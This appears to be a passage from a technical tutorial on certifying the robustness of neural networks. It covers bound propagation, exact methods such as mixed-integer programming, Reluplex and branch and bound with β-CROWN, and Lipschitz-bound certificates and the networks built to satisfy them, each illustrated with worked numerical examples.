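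With two inputs, the triangle gives inexact bounds even for max(x, y). The simplest network for this function is y + ReLU(x − y). When x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the chord above the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2, so the upper bound at x = y = 1 is 1.5 instead of 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) gives exact bounds. Near some point on the line x = y, the only ReLUs that can switch do so on that line. They show that a single ReLU(x − y) can replace all of these without loosening the bounds, which reduces the network to the simple one, whose bounds are inexact.

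Yet max(x, y) is monotone, so evaluating it once, at the top corner of the box, gives its largest value. The theorem also rules out only exact bounds. An earlier result that Baader and colleagues cite shows that for any continuous function on a bounded domain and any chosen tolerance, there is a ReLU network for which even IBP is accurate to within that tolerance.

Multi-neuron relaxations can be exact for max(x, y), but they don't remove the barrier for every network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example in which the first layer has two outputs, u1 and u2. It can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes

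|u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|,

which is at least 1 for every pair that the first layer can produce. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the expression is zero. A verifier that relaxes one layer at a time must therefore allow zero, even if it treats all the neurons in that layer jointly. Multiplying the output weights by a constant makes the error as large as we like.

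Relaxing several layers at once doesn't solve the problem in general. A joint relaxation of the whole network is exact, but Mao and colleagues prove that a verifier that jointly relaxes only a fixed fraction of the layers can fail when layers that copy their inputs are inserted. They have checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They also prove that some equivalent network always has exact bounds under the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation. But their construction limits the output to its true range, so a verifier would have to know the answer before building it. A practical alternative is to split the query into cases and relax each one separately.

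### Sigmoid, softmax and attention

Linear bounds don't require a piecewise linear network. They need only a line above and a line below each activation on its range. The sigmoid bends upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones, which determines the lines that Zhang and colleagues use:

| Range [l, u] | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely negative | chord | tangent |
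| Entirely positive | tangent | chord |
| Contains zero | from the left end, touching the curve | from the right end, touching the curve |

On the range [−1, 2], for example, the upper line starts on the curve at −1 and is tangent to it at about 0.49. If the tangent point would lie beyond the end of the range, CROWN uses the chord, which is a valid bound in that case. The backward substitution then proceeds as before.

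A sigmoid neuron is never stable the way a ReLU can be, because it is not exactly linear on any range. But the gap between the sigmoid and its linear bounds shrinks quickly as the range narrows. The sigmoid's second derivative is at most about 0.096 in absolute value, so a chord over a range of width w on one side of zero is off by at most about 0.096·w²/8, and halving the width cuts this limit to a quarter. The convex barrier remains, and Mao and colleagues extend their result to sigmoid and tanh.

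Softmax turns a list of scores s_1, …, s_n into positive weights that sum to 1:

p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j) = 1 / Σ_j e^(s_j − s_i).

With two scores, the softmax probability of a class is the sigmoid of its score minus the other score. With more, we can write the probability of class i as 1/(1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_j − z_i)), where z_j is the score of class j, and bound it in steps. The differences are linear. The exponential and the reciprocal of a positive number are both convex, so for each, the chord across its input interval is an upper bound on that interval, and any tangent is a lower bound.

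The choice of formula affects how tight the bounds are. Suppose three scores each vary independently between −0.1 and 0.1. Interval bounds on the first form put each weight in about [0.273, 0.407]. The second form gives about [0.290, 0.379], which is exact for a single weight. But a verifier that keeps only these separate ranges loses the constraint that the weights sum to 1, and the three upper limits add up to about 1.14.

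Attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of the input in a transformer, also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. It computes scores by multiplying entries of "query" and "key" vectors, applies softmax, and multiplies the resulting weights by "value" vectors. A product xy is not linear, but if x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative. Expanding this gives a linear lower bound:

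xy ≥ l_x·y + l_y·x − l_x·l_y.

Using an upper limit for one of the factors gives an upper bound in the same way. The error of the lower bound is (x − l_x)(y − l_y), so it is at most the product of the two widths. If both factors vary over a width of 0.2, the error is at most 0.04, and at a width of 0.02 it is at most 0.0004.

These bounds allow backward substitution through attention, and Ladner and colleagues list transformers among the architectures that the verifier α,β-CROWN supports. But verifying an attention layer requires relaxing two sets of products, as well as the exponentials and reciprocals inside softmax. Unlike stable ReLUs, these operations don't become exactly linear when the ball is small, so relaxing them adds some error wherever the input can change their values.

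## How is a piecewise linear network verified exactly?

All of the triangle relaxation's error comes from unstable ReLUs. If we fix their states, finding the smallest margin is a linear program. Its constraints describe the ball and keep each neuron's input on the side of zero that matches its chosen state.

At ε = 0.45 in the ℓ∞ norm, the relaxation of the two-input network gives a lower bound of 1.25 − 3ε = −0.1, which decides nothing. In this ball x1 lies between 0.55 and 1.45, and x2 between 0.05 and 0.95. Only the second ReLU is unstable, with an input x1 − x2 between −0.4 and 1.4, so two linear programs cover the whole ball:

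| State of the second ReLU | Minimise | Extra constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 2·x2 | x1 ≥ x2 | 0.1 |
| Off | x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ x2 | 1.1 |

The smaller result, 0.1, is the true minimum, so the network is robust at this radius. If either result had been negative, the solution of that program would have been a counterexample.

With k unstable neurons there can be 2^k such programs, so exact verifiers try to rule out many combinations of states at once. They do this by mixed-integer programming, by repairing violated ReLUs one at a time, or by branch and bound.

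### A binary variable for each unstable ReLU

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must take whole values. Take an unstable ReLU with input z, known to lie between l and u, and output y. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, so y = z and the ReLU is on. If a = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and the ReLU is off. These constraints describe the ReLU exactly, and a general-purpose solver can then minimise the margin.

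The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on y then combine into the chord of the triangle relaxation, so the first bound for the two-input network is again −0.1. The solver next sets a = 0 and a = 1 separately, and the margin is positive in both cases.

The encoding is correct for any valid l and u, but loose values make the first bound worse. If we knew only that x1 − x2 lies between −10 and 10, the first bound would be −4.65. With limits of −1.4 and 1.4 instead of −0.4 and 1.4, it would be −0.35. Tjeng and colleagues tested the effect of making every neuron's limits symmetric around zero, as in the second example. On one MNIST network, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 to about 4,600 seconds, and 3% of the queries timed out where none had before. Nearly all of the extra time went into computing neuron ranges, because loose limits on early neurons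 loosen the limits on later ones.

The verifier first computes each neuron's range with interval arithmetic. It then solves linear programs only for neurons whose state those ranges don't determine, which roughly halves the total time.

An exact search also finds counterexamples that attacks miss. On an MNIST network at ε = 0.4, the PGD attack showed that 39.22% of test images were misclassified or had a counterexample, while the exact figure was 48.98%.

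### Repairing violated ReLUs

The algorithm in *Reluplex* delays choosing states as long as possible. It gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output, and at first ignores the relation between them. The simplex method finds values that satisfy the linear constraints. The algorithm then picks a ReLU whose output is wrong for its input and corrects one of the two values. This change may violate a linear constraint, and when the simplex method repairs the violation, it may make another ReLU's input and output inconsistent.

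The paper's example uses a network that computes ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), and asks whether some t between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. The search starts with every variable at zero:

1. The output is too small, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it also sets the first ReLU's output to 0.5.
2. The first ReLU's input is still 0, so the algorithm changes it to 0.5.
3. That input equals t, so t becomes 0.5 and the second ReLU's input becomes −0.5.
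4. The second ReLU's output is 0, which is correct for this input, so the search ends.

The algorithm found an answer without choosing whether any ReLU was on or off. If no answer exists, repairs can't succeed, so the algorithm splits a ReLU into its on and off cases after repairing it five times.

It also tightens the limits on its variables as it goes, which can make a split unnecessary. For example, in a counterexample for the two-input network at ε = 0.45, B's score would have to be at least as high as A's, which is never below 0.6. That would require the second ReLU to be on. But the margin would then be 2·x2, which is at least 0.1, so there is no counterexample.

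The original experiment, in 2017, used 45 networks from a prototype of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Each had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, making it about ten times larger than any network that earlier methods could verify. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in 394,517 seconds, an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. Another property was false, and Reluplex took 11 hours to find the counterexample.

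The search for that counterexample did not have to split most ReLUs. It nested splits at most 69 deep, and often, after it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened limits fixed the states of all the others. Verifiers have since become far faster. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports proving 139 properties in the competition's ACAS Xu benchmark in a total of about 150 seconds.

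Solvers for logical formulas use another technique that suits this search. When a combination of states leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the choices that caused it and stores a rule against trying them together again. NeuralSAT, one of the tools that Kaulen and colleagues describe in their report on the 2025 competition, combines such rules with bounds on the neurons.

### Branch and bound

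*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) showed that earlier exact methods were all versions of branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of undecided cases, which at first contains only the whole ball, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, discard the case.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample in the case. If there is one, stop.
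3. Otherwise, split the case in two and add both parts to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the network is robust. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers combine case splitting with bound propagation in this way.

For the two-input network at ε = 0.45, the lower bound on the margin over the whole ball is −0.1, so the verifier splits on the sign of x1 − x2. When the second ReLU is on, the margin is 2·x2, which is at least 0.1. When it is off, the margin is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.6 anywhere in the ball. Both bounds are positive, so one split completes the proof.

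The same split works for every radius ε below 0.5 at which the relaxation fails, because the two bounds, 1 − 2ε and 1.5 − 2ε, are then both positive. Branch and bound therefore proves robustness up to the true radius of 0.5, while the relaxation alone proves it only up to 5/12.

Discarding a case early saves a lot of work. If 20 neurons are unstable and the verifier discards a case after splitting on three of them, it does not have to check the 2^17 (about 131,000) combinations of states of the other 17.

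How quickly the verifier closes cases depends on which neurons it splits. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would raise the lower bound and picks the split with the largest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few neurons with the best estimates and computes the actual bounds after splitting each one. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) argues that on large networks, the choice of neurons can determine whether a query finishes within its time limit.

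### Carrying splits into the bounds

In the off case, the bound of 0.6 is lower than the true minimum of 1.1 because ordinary bound propagation sets the ReLU's output to zero but still minimises over the whole ball. The bound comes from the corner (0.55, 0.05), which is outside the off case because x1 is larger than x2 there and the ReLU is on. A linear program would enforce the constraint that the ReLU is off, but solving one for every case is slow.

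Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, include the constraint in the bound itself. In the off case x1 − x2 is never positive, so adding β(x1 − x2) to the margin can't raise it for any β ≥ 0:

m(x) ≥ x1 + x2 + β(x1 − x2) = (1 + β)x1 + (1 − β)x2.

We can minimise the right-hand side over the whole ball as before. With β = 0 this gives 0.6, and with β = 1 it gives the minimum of 2·x1, which is 1.1 and makes the bound exact for this case.

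Each split neuron has its own multiplier β. Any nonnegative β gives a sound bound, so an optimiser can adjust the multipliers together with the slopes from α-CROWN. If the neuron ranges are held fixed, the best multipliers and slopes give the same bound as the linear program.

The multipliers are also needed for completeness, because some combinations of states can't occur. Suppose two neurons have inputs t − 0.1 and −t − 0.1, where t lies between −1 and 1. Either neuron can be on, but not both. CROWN gives each neuron a range that includes positive values, so it can't detect the contradiction. If its bound for the impossible case is negative and every neuron has a fixed state, no neuron is left to split.

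With β-CROWN, the verifier subtracts β times each input from the margin. The two inputs always sum to −0.2, so this adds 0.2β to the bound. As β increases, the bound grows without limit, which no real input could satisfy, so the verifier can discard the case. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with ReLU splitting is complete, whereas plain CROWN also needs a linear programming solver to detect impossible cases.

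They compared verifiers on 100 robustness queries for a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each:

| Bounding method and splitting rule | Mean time (s) | Mean number of cases | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| Bound propagation without split constraints | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

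With the same splitting rule, the linear programming verifier took over two seconds per case and β-CROWN took less than half a millisecond, so β-CROWN could examine 500 times as many cases in a tenth of the time. Part of this speed comes from graphics processors, and the figures for the other verifiers come from their own papers, so the comparison reflects differences between whole systems as well as methods. Switching to the better splitting rule more than halved the number of cases.

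### Cutting planes

A verifier can also reduce the number of cases by tightening the relaxation in each one. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that removes part of the relaxed set without removing any possible counterexample. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which can add any linear cutting plane to the bound and obtains them from a mixed-integer solver.

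Another method, BICCOS, derives cutting planes from cases that the search has already ruled out. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample has neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off. If a1 and a2 are the binary variables for these neurons, every counterexample must satisfy a1 ≤ a2. The verifier can use this inequality in other cases, including those where it has split neither neuron.

### Clipping the input region

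Clip-and-Verify uses bounds that the verifier has already computed to remove parts of the input region. For the two-input network at ε = 0.45, CROWN's linear lower bound on the margin is

(2·x1 + 16·x2 − 2.8)/9.

A counterexample can exist only where this is zero or negative, which requires x1 + 8·x2 ≤ 1.4. Since x2 is at least 0.05, x1 can be at most 1. Since x1 is at least 0.55, x2 can be at most about 0.106. The remaining box has about 3% of the original area. Everywhere in it, x1 − x2 is positive, so the second ReLU is stable. The margin there is at least 0.1, so clipping has proved the network robust without any split.

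This version is called relaxed clipping, because it replaces the remaining region with a box. The verifier evaluates the linear bounds it already has for each neuron on the smaller box, instead of propagating new bounds through the network. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, this takes 0.3 seconds per case instead of 10. Complete clipping keeps the region's slanted edge and uses it directly to bound selected neurons, which gives tighter bounds but takes more time.

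On the ACAS Xu benchmark, the verifier without clipping needed 7.2 million cases and 281 seconds. Relaxed clipping reduced this to 2.6 million cases and 150 seconds. Complete clipping needed 1.5 million cases but took 169 seconds. On the nn4sys benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of cases but raised the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, because each case took much longer. The largest reduction in cases on any benchmark was 96%, from 142 million to 5 million, but it saved only about a quarter of the time.

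### Should a verifier split inputs or neurons?

Branch and bound can also split the range of an input. For the two-input network at ε = 0.45, we can divide the ball at x2 = 0.5. In the lower half, the second ReLU is always on, and the bound is 0.1. In the upper half, it is still unstable, but CROWN's bound is 0.73. Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete. Dividing the ball at x1 = 1 instead would require another split, because the right half has a bound of 0.1 but the left half has a bound of −0.03.

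Splitting an input's range can tighten the bounds on neurons in every layer. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that splitting a ReLU improves the bounds in earlier layers less easily, and found input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs. Input splitting also works with any activation. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that splitting sigmoid or tanh neurons can improve the bounds but does not make a verifier complete, because fixing the sign of such a neuron's input doesn't make the neuron linear.

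With many inputs, though, each input split achieves little. If a first-layer neuron gives equal weight to all of its d inputs, halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's range by a fraction 1/(2d), which is 10% for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but only 0.06% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Splitting an unstable ReLU makes that neuron linear however many inputs there are. Splitting ReLUs also limits the depth of the search, since each neuron needs at most one split, whereas a verifier can keep halving inputs indefinitely.

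*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) splits only ReLUs. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, and that CORA splits both at once. Ladner and colleagues write that the verifier α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and that it also uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

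### When time runs out

Even a complete verifier may take too long to be practical. In the small CIFAR-10 experiment, the fastest version of β-CROWN examined about 1,760 cases per second, or 6.3 million per hour. If no case closed early, an hour would be enough for a search about 22 splits deep, and a computer ten times as fast would add only three levels. Early pruning lets real searches go deeper, but a query whose cases stay undecided soon exceeds any practical time limit. In the competition, a timeout scores zero points, the same as "unknown".

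An unfinished search can still be useful, because the smallest lower bound among the cases examined so far is a sound bound for the whole ball and rises as the search continues. Wang and colleagues stopped β-CROWN early on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons. It certified 69.9% of the images, compared with 16.0% for CROWN and 51.0% for the multi-neuron method PRIMA. No verifier could have certified more than 84.2%, because the other images were misclassified or had known counterexamples.

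Newer techniques have reduced the undecided share, but much more on some networks than on others. The figures are percentages of test images certified in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. CNN-A and CNN-B are convolutional networks, and the upper limit is the highest percentage any verifier could certify.

| Data and network | β-CROWN | With BICCOS | With BICCOS and clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
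| MNIST, CNN-A | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 47.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 83.3 | 87.5 | 88.9 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 59.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |

On the MNIST network, almost every image now has either a certificate or a known counterexample. On CNN-B, 13.5% of the images have neither, even with all of these techniques combined. A longer time limit would settle some of them, but nobody can predict how long a particular image would take.

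## What does a Lipschitz bound prove?

A complete verifier searches every ball separately, and some of those searches run out of time. If we know a limit on how fast the margin can change, we can skip the search and divide the margin at the input by that limit to get a certified radius.

A function has a Lipschitz bound L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance that its input moves. For the margin this means

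|m(x) − m(x0)| ≤ L‖x − x0‖ for every x.

At distance r from x0 the margin is therefore at least m(x0) − L·r, which stays positive as long as

r < m(x0)/L.

The smallest valid L is the Lipschitz constant. Any larger L also gives a sound certificate, but with a smaller radius. Every ReLU network has a finite L because its slope never becomes infinite, but the slope jumps at creases, so a finite curvature bound may not exist.

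The Lipschitz constant of a piecewise linear function is the largest dual norm of its gradient over all the linear regions. The two-input network has gradients (0, 2), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and all three gradients have ℓ1 norm 2. ℓ2 is its own dual, and the first gradient has ℓ2 norm 2 while the others have √2. The constant is therefore 2 for both norms. At x0 = (1, 0.5) the margin is 1, so the certified radius is 1/2, which is also the true radius.

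The certified radius can be smaller than the distance to the decision boundary. At (0.2, 0.8) the margin is also 1, so the certified ℓ2 radius is again 0.5, but the nearest point on the boundary is 0.8 away. The certificate is loose here because L must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the domain, and the slope at this point is smaller.

### More than two classes

With many classes it is easier to bound the whole vector of scores. Suppose a step of length r changes this vector by at most L·r in ℓ2. If the change is v, the lead of class y over class k changes by v_y − v_k, which is at most √2·‖v‖. The worst case is an equal fall in one score and rise in the other. For v = (−1, 1), the length is √2 and the lead shrinks by 2. The certified radius is therefore

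m(x0)/(√2·L).

The scores of the two-input network have an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of √2, so this again gives 1/2. In ℓ∞ the factor is 2 instead of √2, because both scores can change by the full amount.

L does not depend on the input, so we compute it once for the network. After that, we need only an input's margin to certify it, which we get by running the network once. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs whose correct class leads by a margin of more than √2·L·ε. A classifier can also abstain when the margin is smaller than that.

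Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the radius stays the same. A large margin alone therefore doesn't show that a classifier is robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares two classifiers around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary residual network had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a known Lipschitz bound had a certified radius of about 0.24.

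### Multiplying the layers

The simplest way to find a valid L is to bound each layer's factor and multiply the bounds. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch them by at most 6. ReLU never stretches a distance, so its factor is 1. For a matrix, the ℓ2 factor is the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. The ℓ∞ factor is the largest sum of absolute weights in a row.

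The two-input network has two such steps, from the inputs to the scores and from the scores to the margin:

| Norm | Inputs to scores | Scores to margin | Product | Certified radius | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | √2 | √2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

In ℓ∞ the product is twice the true constant. It combines the worst cases for the two scores, although no single change in the input produces both. Interval bound propagation does the same, and it gave the same radius of 0.25.

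In ℓ2 the product is exact because the first layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), so it stretches every vector by exactly √2. The change in the scores that lowers the margin fastest therefore comes from an input change that the layer stretches by the full √2.

Most trained layers stretch some directions much more than others, and the resulting looseness in the bound multiplies with depth. The identity ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t gives an extreme example. As a network, the left side has two layers, each with a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2, although the function's true Lipschitz constant is 1. If we chain ten copies, the network still returns t, but the product is 1,024, so the certified radius is about a thousandth of the true one.

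### Bounding all layers together

LipSDP is a tighter method that considers every layer at once. It starts from a fact about a single ReLU. If the neuron's input changes by Δz, its output changes by Δy = s·Δz for some s between 0 and 1, so

Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0.

Suppose we can find a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 for each neuron such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 2·Σ_i λ_i Δy_i(Δz_i − Δy_i)

for all values of Δx and Δy, where Δx is the change in the network's input and Δf the change in its output. The right-hand side is never negative for changes that the network can produce, so ‖Δf‖ is at most L‖Δx‖, and L is a valid bound. Both sides are quadratic, so the condition requires a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest L² that meets it is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can handle when the network is small.

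Take the network

10·ReLU(0.1·x1) + 0.1·ReLU(10·x2).

The scale factors cancel, so the network computes ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), and its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is √2. But the first layer has a spectral norm of 10 and the second about 10, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of about 100. LipSDP finds the exact constant, using the multipliers 200 and 0.02, which undo the scaling.

The program's bound can still be loose. Each slope s can take any value between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so for ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) the program allows both slopes to be 1 at once, although the two neurons are never on together. Its bound is therefore 2, no better than the product.

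The main obstacle is computing time. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note that it grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons makes the computation take about eight times as long. They show that the program can be split into a small one for each layer, but the best value for each layer is then its squared spectral norm, which brings back the layer product. They also use only one multiplier per neuron, because other researchers found counterexamples to an earlier version that let multipliers link different neurons.

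### A constant for one ball

A certificate for one ball needs a limit on the slope only inside that ball. Hein and Andriushchenko based a robustness guarantee on this idea in 2017. If L(R) bounds the slope of the margin within distance R of x0, the certified radius is the smaller of

R and m(x0)/L(R).

We can choose whichever R gives the best result. The cap at R is necessary because L(R) tells us nothing about points further away.

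An earlier example added a third neuron to the two-input network by subtracting 8·ReLU(0.25 − x2) from the margin. Below x2 = 0.25 the slope rises from 2 to 10, so the global Lipschitz constant is 10 and certifies a radius of only 0.1. On the ball of radius 0.25 the new neuron is off and the local constant is 2, so the certified radius is 0.25, close to the true radius of 0.3.

To bound the slope over a ball, we can first use bound propagation to find the range of each neuron's input. A stable ReLU then has a slope of exactly 0 or 1, and an unstable one has a slope between 0 and 1. On the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, the first neuron of the original two-input network is always on and the second has some slope s. The gradient of the margin is

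(1 − s, 1 + s).

If we bound the two entries separately, their maximums are 1 and 2, so L = 3 and the radius is 1/3. This is better than the layer product's 1/4 but worse than CROWN's 5/12. If we instead keep s in both entries, their sum is always 2, so L = 2 and the radius is 1/2, which is the true radius.

LipSDP can use the same information, since its condition allows a separate range of slopes for each neuron. ul Abdeen and colleagues compute these ranges by propagating limits on the input through the network. But a local bound has to be recomputed for every input, so one forward pass is no longer enough for a certificate.

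### Why a sampled constant is not enough

CLEVER, a robustness score that researchers at IBM and their colleagues introduced in 2018, instead estimates the local constant by sampling gradients in the ball. It draws many batches of random points, records the largest gradient norm in each batch, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest norm in the whole ball. The score is the margin divided by this estimate.

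The score estimates the robust radius but certifies nothing, because the samples may all miss the part of the ball where the margin changes fastest. Suppose we subtract from the margin of the two-input network a spike of height 2 that covers only the inputs with x2 between 0.2999 and 0.3001. The margin at x2 = 0.3 is now negative, so the true radius is about 0.2. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, a random point lands on the spike with probability 0.0002, so a thousand random points all miss it with probability about 0.82. When they all miss, every measured gradient has a norm of exactly 2, and any extrapolation from these values also gives 2. The resulting radius is 0.5, more than twice the true one. A larger sample would probably hit this spike, but we could always make the spike narrower.

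Overestimating the Lipschitz constant only makes a certificate smaller, but underestimating it makes the certificate invalid. Power iteration, the usual algorithm for computing spectral norms, also carries this risk because its estimates approach the norm from below. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. For a matrix that stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1.9, starting from an equal mix of the two, the first estimate is 1.951, and after ten iterations it is 1.989. If we used the first estimate for each of 20 such layers, the certified radius would be 65% too large. *Lipschitz Thinking* recommends Gram iteration instead, which approaches the norm from above and so gives a valid bound even if we stop early.

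### How hard is the exact constant?

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is about as hard as complete verification. According to Froese and colleagues, Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the ℓ2 constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard with just one hidden layer, and Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 that even approximating the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ constants is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. This holds even if the approximation can be off by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size.

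Froese and colleagues extend the hardness result to every ℓp norm and to networks with few inputs. For two hidden layers, they show that even approximating the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor is hard. The argument starts with a network with one hidden layer for which it is hard to decide whether the output is ever positive, and passes that output through one more ReLU. If the original output is never positive, the new network returns zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is zero. Otherwise the constant is positive. An estimate within any fixed factor would be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so it would reveal whether the original output is ever positive.

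Lipschitz constants are easier to compute for some convex networks. In an input-convex network, every weight after the first layer is nonnegative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. The possible gradients can then be described compactly by linear constraints. The ℓ1 constant is the largest absolute value of any single gradient entry, and finding it takes 2d linear programs for d inputs. The ℓ∞ constant is the largest sum of the entries' absolute values, and finding it takes one program for each combination of signs, or 2^d in total. This is feasible for five inputs, which require 32 programs, but not for an image.

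Convexity does not make the ℓ2 constant easy. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study the simplest networks of this kind,

f(x) = ReLU(a_1·x) + … + ReLU(a_n·x).

The gradient at x is the sum of the vectors a_i whose neurons are on, and the ℓ2 constant is the length of the longest vector we can make by adding some of the a_i. For (1, 1) and (1, −1), the longest is their sum, (2, 0), so the constant is 2. With a hundred vectors, there are 2^100 selections to compare. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that deciding whether the constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. The problem is also W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast whenever there are few inputs. Both results hold even when the constant is taken over only the unit ball.

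An approximation is feasible here for a fixed accuracy and few inputs. But the running time of known algorithms grows roughly as 1/η to a power proportional to d, where η is the permitted error. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, under a standard assumption, no deterministic algorithm can replace this with a power that doesn't depend on d.

These theorems concern the worst case, so good upper bounds may still be possible for particular networks. But they are a reason to choose the Lipschitz constant first and then train a network that cannot exceed it.

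### Networks built to have a constant of 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. But the certificate m/L is exact only if the margin m falls at the full rate L on the way to the decision boundary. If each layer shrinks distances a little, a deep network produces small margins, so its certificates are valid but tiny.

Orthogonal matrices solve this for the linear layers, because they preserve the length of every vector. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes three ways to train with them:

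- Add a penalty to the training objective that pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one. The weights end up close to orthogonal but rarely reach it, so the constant may exceed 1.
- Compute each matrix from free parameters with a formula whose result is always orthogonal. One example is the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ can be any square matrix. For two inputs the result is a rotation, and training adjusts its angle.
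- Start with orthogonal matrices and use an optimiser whose every step leads to another orthogonal matrix.

Convolutional layers are harder to make orthogonal. They apply the same small matrix of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image, and an orthogonal kernel does not make the whole layer orthogonal. Some methods therefore transform the image into its component frequencies, where the convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and make each of those matrices orthogonal.

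The activation also has to preserve length, and ReLU does not, because it replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the margin for an input t should be |t| − 1, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. At t = 3 the certified radius is then 2, which is the exact distance to the decision boundary. A ReLU network can compute |t| as ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), but its two layers each have a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2. To bring the product down to 1 we have to halve the margin, which also halves the certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a proof by Anil, Lucas and Grosse that no plain stack of ReLU layers with norms of at most 1 can compute |t|.

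Anil and his colleagues proposed an activation called GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it replaces a pair (a, b) with its maximum and minimum. Sorting does not change the length of the vector. A network with two linear layers can use GroupSort to compute |t|. The first layer produces t/√2 and −t/√2, GroupSort puts the larger one first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. Both layers have a norm of exactly 1.

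ReLU can also be used without this loss if the layer has a shortcut connection that adds its input to its output. For a single number,

t − 2·ReLU(t) = −|t|,

which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports a 2025 proof that ReLU networks with shortcuts of this kind can approximate any function with a constant of 1 on a bounded domain. Anil and his colleagues had proved a similar result for GroupSort, but in the ℓ∞ norm. Both results are limited to functions with a single output, so they cover a margin between two classes but not a whole vector of scores.

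### LipNeXt

Until recently, networks of this kind were small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) attribute this to the extra computation that orthogonal layers require. Formulas that produce an orthogonal matrix add computation to every training step, and orthogonal convolutions add more. Their network, LipNeXt, uses neither.

It uses the third training method from the list. Each update multiplies a weight matrix by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A, which makes exp(A) orthogonal. Large networks need small training steps, so a few terms of a series, such as I + A + A²/2, usually approximate exp(A) accurately enough. To stop the small errors from accumulating, the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data.

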